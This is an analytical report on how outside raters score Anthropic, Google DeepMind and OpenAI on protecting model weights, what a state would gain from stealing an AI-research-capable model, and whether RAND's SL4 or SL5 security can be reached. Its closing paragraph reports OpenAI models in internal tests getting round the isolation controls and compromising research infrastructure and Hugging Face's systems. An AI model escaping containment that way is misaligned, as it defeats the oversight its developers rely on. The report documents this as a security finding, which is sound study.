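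A low rating could mean that a company's security target is too low, that the company has not committed to reaching it, or that its current security falls short of it. Raters who work from published documents can judge the commitment fairly well but can say almost nothing about current security. To judge the target, they have to decide which attackers it should stop.

### Three ratings and their methods

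The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven independent experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. Weight security appears mainly in the "safety frameworks" area, as one part of a broad indicator on how companies reduce risks.

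In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a risk management non-profit. They used 65 criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave each a fixed weight. One group of criteria covers whether a company names a security goal for each capability threshold. Another covers whether it describes the measures for reaching that goal, shows that they are sufficient and has outsiders verify them.

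This study covers OpenAI's current framework but older versions of Anthropic's (version 2.2) and Google's (version 3.0). SaferAI also publishes ratings online, which it last updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

AI Lab Watch, by Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), is the scorecard with a criterion for AI research. It lists actions that companies could take to improve safety and collects public information on whether they take them. Under its security criterion, companies should prepare to protect weights and code "by the time AI massively boosts R&D", even against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. This is close to RAND's definition of SL5.

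| Rating | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C+ | C | C |
| Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | B− | C | C+ |
| Stelling and colleagues, overall | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Stelling and colleagues, security goals | 30% | 63% | 5% |
| Stelling and colleagues, security measures | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Stein-Perlman, security once AI massively boosts research | 3% | 5% | 0% |

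The last row assumes that AI Lab Watch kept the order of companies it used in July 2025.

### Whether the targets are high enough

Stein-Perlman is the only one of these raters who compares the companies with a fixed level of protection. None of the three frameworks sets a target above about SL4 for an AI research threshold, so a company could meet its own target and still score poorly on his criterion. The low scores depend on his view that at least roughly SL5 is necessary. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 research projects on extreme security.

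The gap between 3% and 5% means little. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he still thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

Stelling and colleagues judged whether a company had clearly stated a goal, not whether the goal was high enough. They warn that a company could score well even if its thresholds are too lax to catch a dangerous model in time. A company could likewise score well with a security goal that is too low.

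Google scored 75% for describing its security goals in words, because it cites RAND's levels and gives reasons for each. It scored 50% for quantitative goals, and Anthropic, with 10%, was the only other company to score above zero. Google's quantitative score looks generous, because a goal such as "likely" stopping a crime syndicate doesn't give a probability of theft.

G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored highest for describing goals, at 90%. Its framework calls for security that would make theft highly unlikely, even by state-sponsored attackers. SaferAI helped write that framework, as disclosed in the study.

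OpenAI scored 10% because it does not state how much protection is enough. Anthropic scored 50%, and Stelling and colleagues mainly criticized it for not having defined a security goal for ASL-4. They do not score AI research thresholds separately, but the missing goal directly affects Anthropic's higher AI research threshold, which at the time required ASL-4 security. OpenAI has a similar gap at its Critical level.

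Anthropic has since named SL4 in its advice to the industry. The blogger thezvi welcomed that level but objected to how weakly the new policy binds Anthropic, which a higher target would not have changed.

The institute's panel could consider how high a company's security target was, but it did not grade this separately. None of the institute's main recommendations to the three companies concerns weight security. The most closely related are its calls to all three for measurable thresholds. Without them, a company can delay meeting a high security target by deciding that no model has crossed the threshold.

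The panel's evidence included one outside standard for security goals, the European Union's Code of Practice. Companies that sign it are asked to state which attackers their security should stop. Google's framework states this, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not. The institute provided the Code as background and did not tell the panel to grade against it.

### Whether the companies have promised to reach them

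The ranking of the three companies changes on security measures. Google states its goals more clearly, but Anthropic and OpenAI describe in more detail what they would do.

The developers' frameworks give less detail about controls at the higher security levels. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out ASL-2 controls in six categories, from offices to suppliers, but described ASL-3 mostly by its goals. OpenAI lists controls for High models but none for Critical ones. For AI research, the published controls are therefore most detailed for the models a state would have least reason to steal.

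Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, the highest of the twelve companies. Its framework devotes nearly three pages to them, names specific encryption standards and describes using mathematical methods to check that critical components work correctly. Other companies could publish more than they do. But a high score reflects precise description, and the controls described may still fail against an intelligence service.

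All three companies scored 25% for evidence that their measures would be sufficient. Each plans to test its security, but none had shown in advance that its measures would meet the goal. For outside verification, Anthropic and OpenAI also scored 25%, and Google scored 0%. OpenAI requires independent security audits for High models, while Anthropic had described plans for audits without making them mandatory.

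Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for wording such as "may consider" than for "will". This affected scores on the criterion for halting development when safeguards are not ready, where Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 50% and Google scored at most 25%. Anthropic earned its score for a commitment it dropped a few months later.

The raters object in particular to exceptions based on what competitors do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose frameworks allow such comparisons, including all three discussed here. GovAI thinks it is often appropriate to ask how much a model adds to existing risk. Stelling and colleagues see a danger in using competitors as the baseline, because when one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs and still compare well.

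They also report the response of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on with weaker safeguards. That concern is fair, but it supports allowing an exception more than it supports leaving the exception's limits vague.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework included an exception that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

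The raters also criticise how companies revise their promises. Stelling and colleagues marked Anthropic down for excluding more insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 standard one week before it released Claude Opus 4, a model that required that standard. They also criticised a lack of justification, but Anthropic gave reasons for the change, although the one for weapons was weak. The timing is therefore the stronger complaint.

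Stelling and colleagues marked Google down for the vaguer thresholds, unnamed decision-makers and new comparisons with competitors in version 3.0. They object that outsiders cannot tell whether such changes reflect learning or retreat unless the company explains them. Version 3.1 partly meets this objection by including a change log. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length.

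The institute's panel criticized that rewrite, and similar changes at other companies, more harshly. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One reviewer called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

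The institute recommended that Anthropic and Google reverse their retreat from commitments to pause. It also asked Google to clarify who has the authority to decide, since it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group.

In its defence, Anthropic argues that pausing alone could let the least careful developers set the pace. The panel graded OpenAI before the company restricted work on Astra in August 2026 under its rule for Critical models. That restriction makes OpenAI's promise somewhat more credible, although the company interpreted "halt" narrowly.

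### Where the ratings agree and where they conflict

The institute's panel and Stelling and colleagues both rank Anthropic's framework first of the three, OpenAI's second and Google's third. The ratings are not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading.

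Google's low rank in the SaferAI study is due in large part to how the study weights its criteria. The study has four areas, each worth a quarter of the total score. Security goals make up about 1.7% of the total (35% of 30% of 65% of one area) and security measures about 4.4% (35% of half of another area), so together they account for only about 6% of a company's score.

On those two groups alone, using the study's own weights, Anthropic scores about 37%, Google 36% and OpenAI 30%. Google trails Anthropic by 14 points overall but by only about one point here. Most of the overall gap comes from other areas, above all risk governance, where Google scored 11% and Anthropic 49%. The overall scores are therefore not a reliable guide for a reader who cares mainly about weight security.

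Stelling and colleagues judged an earlier Anthropic policy that tied its AI research thresholds to required security standards. The institute's panel judged version 3.2, which had replaced those requirements with plans and recommendations, and still gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. The institute praised the framework's relative detail and its commitments to outside audits. It keeps individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much the loss of required security standards affected the grade.

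AI Lab Watch and the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues disagree more visibly about how Google and Meta compare. Overall, AI Lab Watch gave Google 20% and Meta 5%, while the SaferAI study gave them 20% and 21%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their rating covering only the text of the frameworks, in which Meta makes more explicit promises about analysing threats and monitoring released models. Other ratings also credit safety research and reports on individual models.

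The two ratings rank the three companies' security targets in the same order, with Google first and OpenAI last. The scores are far apart because the ratings measure different things. Google earned 63% for stating clear goals and 5% for preparing to stop the strongest attackers, and both scores could be fair.

### What the ratings can show about actual security

None of these ratings can show how well a company protects its weights today. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess spending on weight protection because companies rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute because a company could test its model's hacking ability thoroughly and still store the weights on a badly guarded server.

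The SaferAI scores could mislead in either direction. A company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly, while one with a detailed framework could score well without following it. Stelling and colleagues give an example from another area of safety, in which xAI released Grok 4 without a report on the model even though its framework had committed it to sharing test results.

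Companies' own publications about their security add little. One of Anthropic's 2026 Risk Reports is about a hundred pages long, but its appendix on weight security is roughly two pages. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman asked whether companies' security claims were valid for models that might help extremists make biological weapons. The companies' case for releasing those models depends partly on extremists being unable to steal the weights, yet some companies did not claim to be secure against hacker groups. Companies would need stronger evidence of security for a model that could automate AI research, because the likely thieves include states.

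With a company's permission, outsiders can examine confidential material, as METR did for Anthropic's claims about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI research might speed up substantially before it became fully automated. The review did not rate the protection of the weights. For weight security, the nearest equivalent is the outside audit that OpenAI requires for High models. The audit's value to the public will depend on whether the published summaries state which attackers the auditors tested for and what they found.

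## What a thief would gain from stolen weights

Someone who stole a model that could automate AI research would gain the equivalent of a large research staff almost at once. They would still need chips to run the model and test its ideas, so the theft would help a rival with plenty of computing power far more than one with little. Researchers disagree about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and the available data do not settle the question. The company they stole from would also go on to build a better model.

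### The case that theft is decisive

RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. A model that does research would be worth even more to a thief, because each copy can do the work of a researcher. The thief can run as many copies as its chips allow without recruiting or training anyone.

The gain could also compound. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes how this could happen once an AI can fully replace human researchers. The number of AI researchers then depends on how many chips are available to run them and how efficient their algorithms are. As they improve the algorithms, the same chips can run more copies, which improve the algorithms further.

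A state that stole the weights could devote nearly all its chips to automated AI research, while a company needs many of its own to serve customers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead over China "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets, or by training on the outputs of American models.

### The case that it is limited

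Stealing a model does not make the thief equal to the developer, because the developer has the model too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, similarly argues that if a new technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains.

The thief would also lack the software around the model, which is why Google DeepMind expects workflows to matter more than the weights alone at its lower research threshold. The developer's staff know which experiments have failed and which tasks the model does badly, and little of that knowledge is in the weights. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of automated research, treats research tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. A thief with few good researchers would get stuck on those tasks until an AI model could do them all.

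Theft would also add little if the thief could download an equally capable model that another company had released openly.

### A worked illustration

A simple formula shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers are invented and are not a forecast:

research output = labour^0.4 × computing power^0.6

With these exponents, 10% more computing power raises output by about 6%, and 10% more labour raises it by about 4%.

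Suppose the leading company has one unit of each input, so its output is 1. The thief has as much research labour as the leader but only a tenth of the computing power, so its output is 0.1^0.6, or about 0.25 of the leader's. It then steals a model that gives it ten times as much research labour. This multiplies its output by 10^0.4, or about 2.5, bringing it to 0.63 of the leader's.

The theft more than doubles the thief's speed but still leaves it slower than the leader was originally. The leader can also use the model. If it too gains ten times the labour, its pace rises to 2.5, and the thief is back at a quarter of the leader's pace. In this example, the theft keeps the thief from falling to a tenth of the leader's pace but does not let it catch up.

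The thief also needs chips to run the model. If it uses half its chips for that, only half remain for experiments, and its pace drops from 0.63 to 0.42. It might not be able to run that many copies. If AI did all the research on both sides, and each side ran copies in proportion to its chips, the thief would have a tenth of the leader's labour and a tenth of its computing power, so it would work at a tenth of the leader's pace.

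The results depend heavily on the exponents. In the table, 1 is the leader's pace before it used the model.

| Exponent for labour | Exponent for computing power | Thief's pace before the theft | With ten times the labour | With ten times the labour, and half the chips running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
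| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

If labour matters more than computing power, the thief progresses faster than the leader originally did. If computing power matters much more, the thief gains little. In the bottom row, using half the chips to run the model makes the thief slower than before the theft, so the thief would do better to run fewer copies.

The size of the gap in computing power matters just as much. With the original exponents, a thief with half the leader's chips would start at a pace of 0.66, and ten times the labour would raise that to 1.66.

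### Whether labour can replace computing power

One way to estimate the exponents is to look at spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each exponent equals that input's share of the cost. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. With an exponent of one third for labour, the thief in the example would reach 0.46 after the theft.

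*Why America Wins*, a commentary by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts OpenAI's spending on computing power at six times its spending on labour. That implies an exponent of about 0.14 for labour, and the thief would reach only 0.19. Neither figure isolates spending on research, so both are rough guides, but they suggest that 0.4 is, if anything, generous to the thief.

The formula also assumes that labour can replace chips to the same degree however scarce the chips become. Whitfill and Wu tested this by using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a company swaps one input for another as relative prices change. The illustration assumes a value of 1. A thief can make up for missing chips more easily if the value is higher, but extra labour eventually stops helping if it is lower.

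They got two opposite answers. When they compared labour with total research computing power, they estimated 2.58, which means researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips, for instance by designing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. In the other version, they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its latest model. Models have grown quickly, so each such experiment now needs much more computing power. This gave an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

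Whitfill and Wu advise caution. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research computing power was always a third of training computing power. Which version applies may depend on the thief's goal. A thief who wants to make small models cheaper could learn a lot from small experiments, while one who wants to overtake the leader would probably need large ones.

More recent work has not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, acknowledges that a shortage of chips for experiments could hold back progress but does not model this effect.

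Cunningham and colleagues asked when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. They calculated that this would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%. A thief unable to buy more chips would be in a similar position, so on that estimate it could not yet rely on a stolen model to start a self-sustaining acceleration. But the figure has been rising, and the researchers do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

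A model that could do all the research would remove the shortage of skilled people but not of chips. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace.

### How much computing power a thief would have

Most of this literature treats China as the rival. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) compared one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They used satellite images to count and measure the Huawei site's cooling units, worked out how much power its buildings could use, and combined this with data on chip sales.

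They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, and they expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028. In the illustration, a thief with 7% of the leader's computing power would start at 0.20 and reach 0.51 with ten times the labour.

Comparing two sites leaves out the computing power a government could get by combining several. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Huawei's. China's total computing power is roughly a seventh of America's according to *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency, and a ninth according to Parrack. The gap could persist, because Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth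 as much computing power as Nvidia.

But the gap between individual laboratories is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. Theft would give the Chinese laboratory equally capable AI, at least for a while, and its research would then move at slightly more than half the American pace.

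The gap could shrink further if China pooled its chips. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that China would put chips equal to 10% of the world's AI computing power into one national project. It expected the leading American company to have 15% to 20%. A tenfold shortage is therefore a reasonable assumption for a single weak competitor but may be far too large for a determined state.

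A criminal gang could sell the weights or use them for fraud, but it would have few chips for AI research. Another leading developer might have as many chips as the victim, along with the tools and staff to use the model immediately.

### How much of the research AI does now

The value of a theft today depends on how much current models contribute to research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of one research task, choosing the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice was at least as good as a human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

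Other measures ask how much more work people get done. Cunningham and colleagues collected several:

- Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a self-reported gain of about four times.
- The number of lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

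These figures are much higher than estimates for research as a whole. By August 2026 Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but the company still estimated that its research had sped up less than twofold. The illustration suggests one reason for the difference. If AI made labour four times as productive and computing power stayed the same, output would rise only about 1.7-fold (4^0.4).

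A thief would probably gain a limited advantage from a current model. The thief would have to adapt its tools and habits to the model. Most plausible thieves with many chips also already use AI in their research, so they would gain only the difference between the stolen model and the best one they already have. That difference could become much larger if the stolen model could replace researchers and theirs could not.

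Running such models takes a growing share of developers' chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A thief who wanted the same help would need a similar amount of computing power.

### How fast a stolen model goes out of date

In his essay, Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Stealing the best American model could erase that lead immediately, but the lead would start to grow again once the developer trained a successor.

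A stolen model might soon be outdated if the thief could not keep up with advances in computing power and algorithms. According to figures from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the computing power that goes into leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase effective computing power about 15-fold a year, or nearly fourfold in six months.

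A stolen copy would remain as capable of research as on the day of the theft, and the thief could train it further or try to steal its successor. It would lose value relative to the developer's newer models, and if automation doubled the developer's pace of progress, the copy would go out of date about twice as fast.

If the developer slowed down for safety reasons, the stolen copy would stay close to the best models for longer, which would make the theft more valuable. Parrack favours a slower pace partly because it would give American companies time to improve their security, but that benefit depends on the companies using the time to do so.

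### Theft in the "AI 2027" scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario that includes such a theft. One of its supplements, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts that China will steal the leading American company's most advanced model in early 2027. Dean drew partly on anonymous polls at AI security workshops, which found strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. The polls show what some security professionals expect, but they are not evidence that the theft will happen or of what it would achieve.

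Even with the stolen weights, China stays three to six months behind through 2028 in this scenario, mainly because it has fewer chips. AI Futures Project also estimated that a thousandfold increase in research talent, with every AI worker as good as the best human researchers, would make progress only 25 times as fast. That implies a labour exponent of about 0.47 in the formula above, which is slightly more favourable to the thief than 0.4.

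The date of the predicted theft has not yet arrived, so only other parts of the scenario can be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At that pace, the events predicted for early 2027 would happen around autumn 2027, although a theft also depends on security and on decisions in Beijing.

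Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario, so they were assessing their own work. But forecasters from FutureSearch, who had expected slower progress, also wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have clarified that they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

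State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack.

### Algorithmic secrets

A thief might gain more from knowing how to build the next model than from a copy of the current one. RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights covers techniques for designing and training models, improving them after training, and running them more efficiently. From 2012 to 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would let a developer match an older model with about an eighth of the chips, enough to offset most of a tenfold disadvantage in chip numbers.

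One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

Secrets are also much easier to smuggle out than weights. Dean compares stealing 1 kilobyte of important research notes with stealing a 2-terabyte model, which is about two billion times larger (Dean says about a million). A limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for years would not stop a short message. Dean also estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

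Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted thought that approaches that target people, such as getting an employee to reveal information in conversation, were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights too.

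One reason to give secrets less priority is that many spread without theft, because companies publish papers, hire one another's researchers and study rival products. AI Futures Project thinks this is why the main developers are within about a year of one another. If a technique will become public in three months, protecting it gains the developer only those three months. This argument will weaken if AI speeds up research so much that a three-month lead is worth a great deal.

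None of the three companies sets a security level for algorithmic secrets at its AI research thresholds, and the levels Google and Anthropic recommend cover only weights. OpenAI's staff access controls and monitoring would also protect some code and documents, but OpenAI does not say how hard this material should be to steal. RAND's separate scale for insights came out after Google and OpenAI issued their current frameworks.

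Meeting a target for secrets at the top two levels of RAND's scale for insights might require a company to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and divide projects so that few people know the whole method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to disrupt daily work more than equally strong protection for weights would. Without such a target, however, a company could secure its weights at SL4 and still lose the method for building its next model if a researcher revealed too much at a conference.

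## Whether Security Levels 4 and 5 can be reached, and whether 4 is enough

SL4 is the highest level that Google or Anthropic recommends for a model that can automate AI research. RAND did not design SL4 to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, so some security specialists want SL5 for such a model. Others doubt that SL5 would work, or think it would slow research too much. Neither level is close to being reached. A news report in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

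### The case for SL5

The leading states can each run more than a hundred standard operations a year, and SL4 should stop most of them. Supporters of SL5 argue that any state would treat stealing an automated AI researcher as more than a standard operation. Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 Task Force's standard, expect such a model to be worth more to its developer for internal research than for sale to customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to acquire it or to stop the developer from benefiting from it.

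SL5 could matter even if a state gained little from theft, because the state might still want to sabotage a developer. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the Task Force's co-lead, argued that the incentive for sabotage would rise steeply once AI did much of the research, even if China had drawn level with the United States. A developer that lost weeks or months to sabotage at that point might never catch up.

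SL4 could also fail against the attackers it covers, because it would probably stop most but not all of their operations, and a state can try repeatedly.

Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 to the industry, but it also wants the level to depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. If those attackers include a state willing to mount a top-priority operation, Anthropic's reasoning supports SL5 rather than SL4.

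Whether a state would try to steal the weights therefore depends largely on what it would gain. A state that expected to stay behind because it lacked chips might not spend one of its few top-priority operations on the weights, especially if it could learn the developer's methods more easily. A state ready to pool its chips would have a stronger motive.

### What SL5 would take

In the Task Force's draft, the whole research network has no connection to outside networks, and the weights stay in smaller enclaves within it. Only systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model, operate inside an enclave, and they run only code that staff have tested and signed. Each enclave must fit within one facility and have a physical cap on outgoing data.

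Researchers could work from other sites, including offices in San Francisco, but only in areas that follow parts of the US government's building standards for classified information. To enter those areas without an escort, they would need to pass the strictest of five levels of vetting.

The draft calls for AI chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Current commercial chips fall short of this, and manufacturers need years to develop such features. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether encrypted links between distant sites could withstand an attack by a state. If the links could not, training one model across several sites might become impractical. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse it.

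Estimates of time and cost are rough. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a plan from the creators of RAND's scale for a government-led effort over two to three years. The government would own the full-scale SL5 facilities, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. IFP does not separate the cost of security from the cost of any large data centre, so the additional cost of SL5 is unclear. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests the necessary research and development could take five years.

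Companies have weak reasons to pay for SL5 themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that each added layer of protection costs much more than the last, while benefits such as lower national security risks go to society. IFP gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden weakness in an AI system for use in a war, which would not hurt the developer's peacetime profits. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that the U.S. government should treat the security of these companies as its own responsibility.

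As a compromise, IFP and the Task Force both propose developing the tools and facilities for SL5 without yet requiring anyone to use them. IFP argues that this would not in itself slow AI progress, because researchers would be inconvenienced only if the country decided it needed the protection.

The compromise may come too late for the first models that need it. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the taskforce, expects companies on the present course to cross automated AI research thresholds before they reach SL5. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold.

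### Whether RAND ruled SL5 out

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it accurately quoted RAND as stating that SL5 is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". In its 2024 report, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible at all, and separately that carrying out every SL5 measure would probably require such assistance. It did not claim that SL5 is impossible without government help.

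RAND thought that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so several of the SL5 measures had to be developed first. But it left out any measure that depended on novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. It also said that serving a model to customers at SL5 needed more work.

A company that used a model only for its own research would avoid much of that problem, but it would still have to train models and run experiments in isolation. RAND's August 2026 design for SL5 data centres doesn't cover that work, because it is for running finished models. The 2024 statement is therefore out of date as a general claim about SL5, but nobody has yet shown that a whole AI laboratory could work at that level.

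Specialists disagree about whether companies could reach SL4 alone. Thiergart thinks only SL5 requires industry and government to work together. The 2025 policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that companies would already need help from their state's intelligence and security agencies at the upper end of SL4.

### The case for stopping at SL3 or SL4

The main drawback of higher security levels is slower research. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. Even Thiergart, who favours SL5, thinks AI companies could not practically divide information between teams as strictly as US classified programmes do. She considers government clearances too slow and doubts that leading engineers would move to remote sites beside the data centres. Many of those engineers are not US citizens, and she does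 not think the companies could replace them.

A company and its government might judge this slowdown differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose strict isolation slowed a company's research by 20%, so that it lost 2.4 months of progress a year. If the company led its Chinese rivals by eight months, it would take more than three years to lose that lead, whereas a theft could erase it immediately. But an American competitor one month behind would catch up in five months.

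Another objection is that many researchers need to work closely with the model every day. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces can help, and the Task Force's separate enclaves apply the same idea. The enclaves would help less with interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, because the draft places that work inside them. Some safety research would therefore face the tightest restrictions.

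SL5 may also not be worth building. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, it would not stop the attackers it is meant to stop, and if the most optimistic are right, the SL3 measures would already stop them.

Breaches at government agencies give the pessimists some support. RAND's SL5 list includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret US information, but RAND also notes severe breaches at US intelligence agencies. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), officials suspect hackers tied to China of entering sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. These cases show that well-funded organisations with strict rules can fail, but SL5 could still be useful, since the networks may not have met it and better defences still make an attack harder.

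For a company below SL3, the choice between SL4 and SL5 affects its immediate work less than the dispute suggests. RAND generally advises companies to implement one level well before investing in the next, because cost and effort rise steeply. But a company that needs to reach several levels within a few years may have to start the slowest measures early.

### How secure the companies are now

Public estimates of companies' security levels come mostly from outsiders. The 2025 policy paper stated that no company met SL3. The same year, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4 measures.

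The latest estimate comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, summarized in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that RAND's assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems, so the ratings are an informed outside view rather than the result of an inspection. Reuters could not verify the report. Faisal gives no rating for Google.

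Anthropic's own statements support this. Faisal reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic treated both sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws as outside the scope of its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer had security good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. If the outside rating is right, Anthropic reached its AI research threshold with security about one level or more below what it recommends to the industry at that point.

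The outside audits that OpenAI requires would not establish its level on RAND's scale, because its controls do not refer to that scale. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), both companies have also recruited from US intelligence to counter state espionage. RAND lists experience with intelligence agencies among its SL4 measures, so this hiring is a sensible step towards that level, but it is weak evidence of how well the weights are protected today.

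### Security incidents in 2026

Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme (Rao, 2026, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they reached private code. It is unclear whether they could also have reached model weights. The incident shows that a small team with a commercially available model could enter part of a leading developer's systems, but a company may guard its weights much more strictly than its code.

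In another case, during internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* names infrastructure, but not weights, as what the models compromised inside the company. The isolation failed against capable models, but the incident does not show that they tried to copy themselves or that stronger controls would also have failed.

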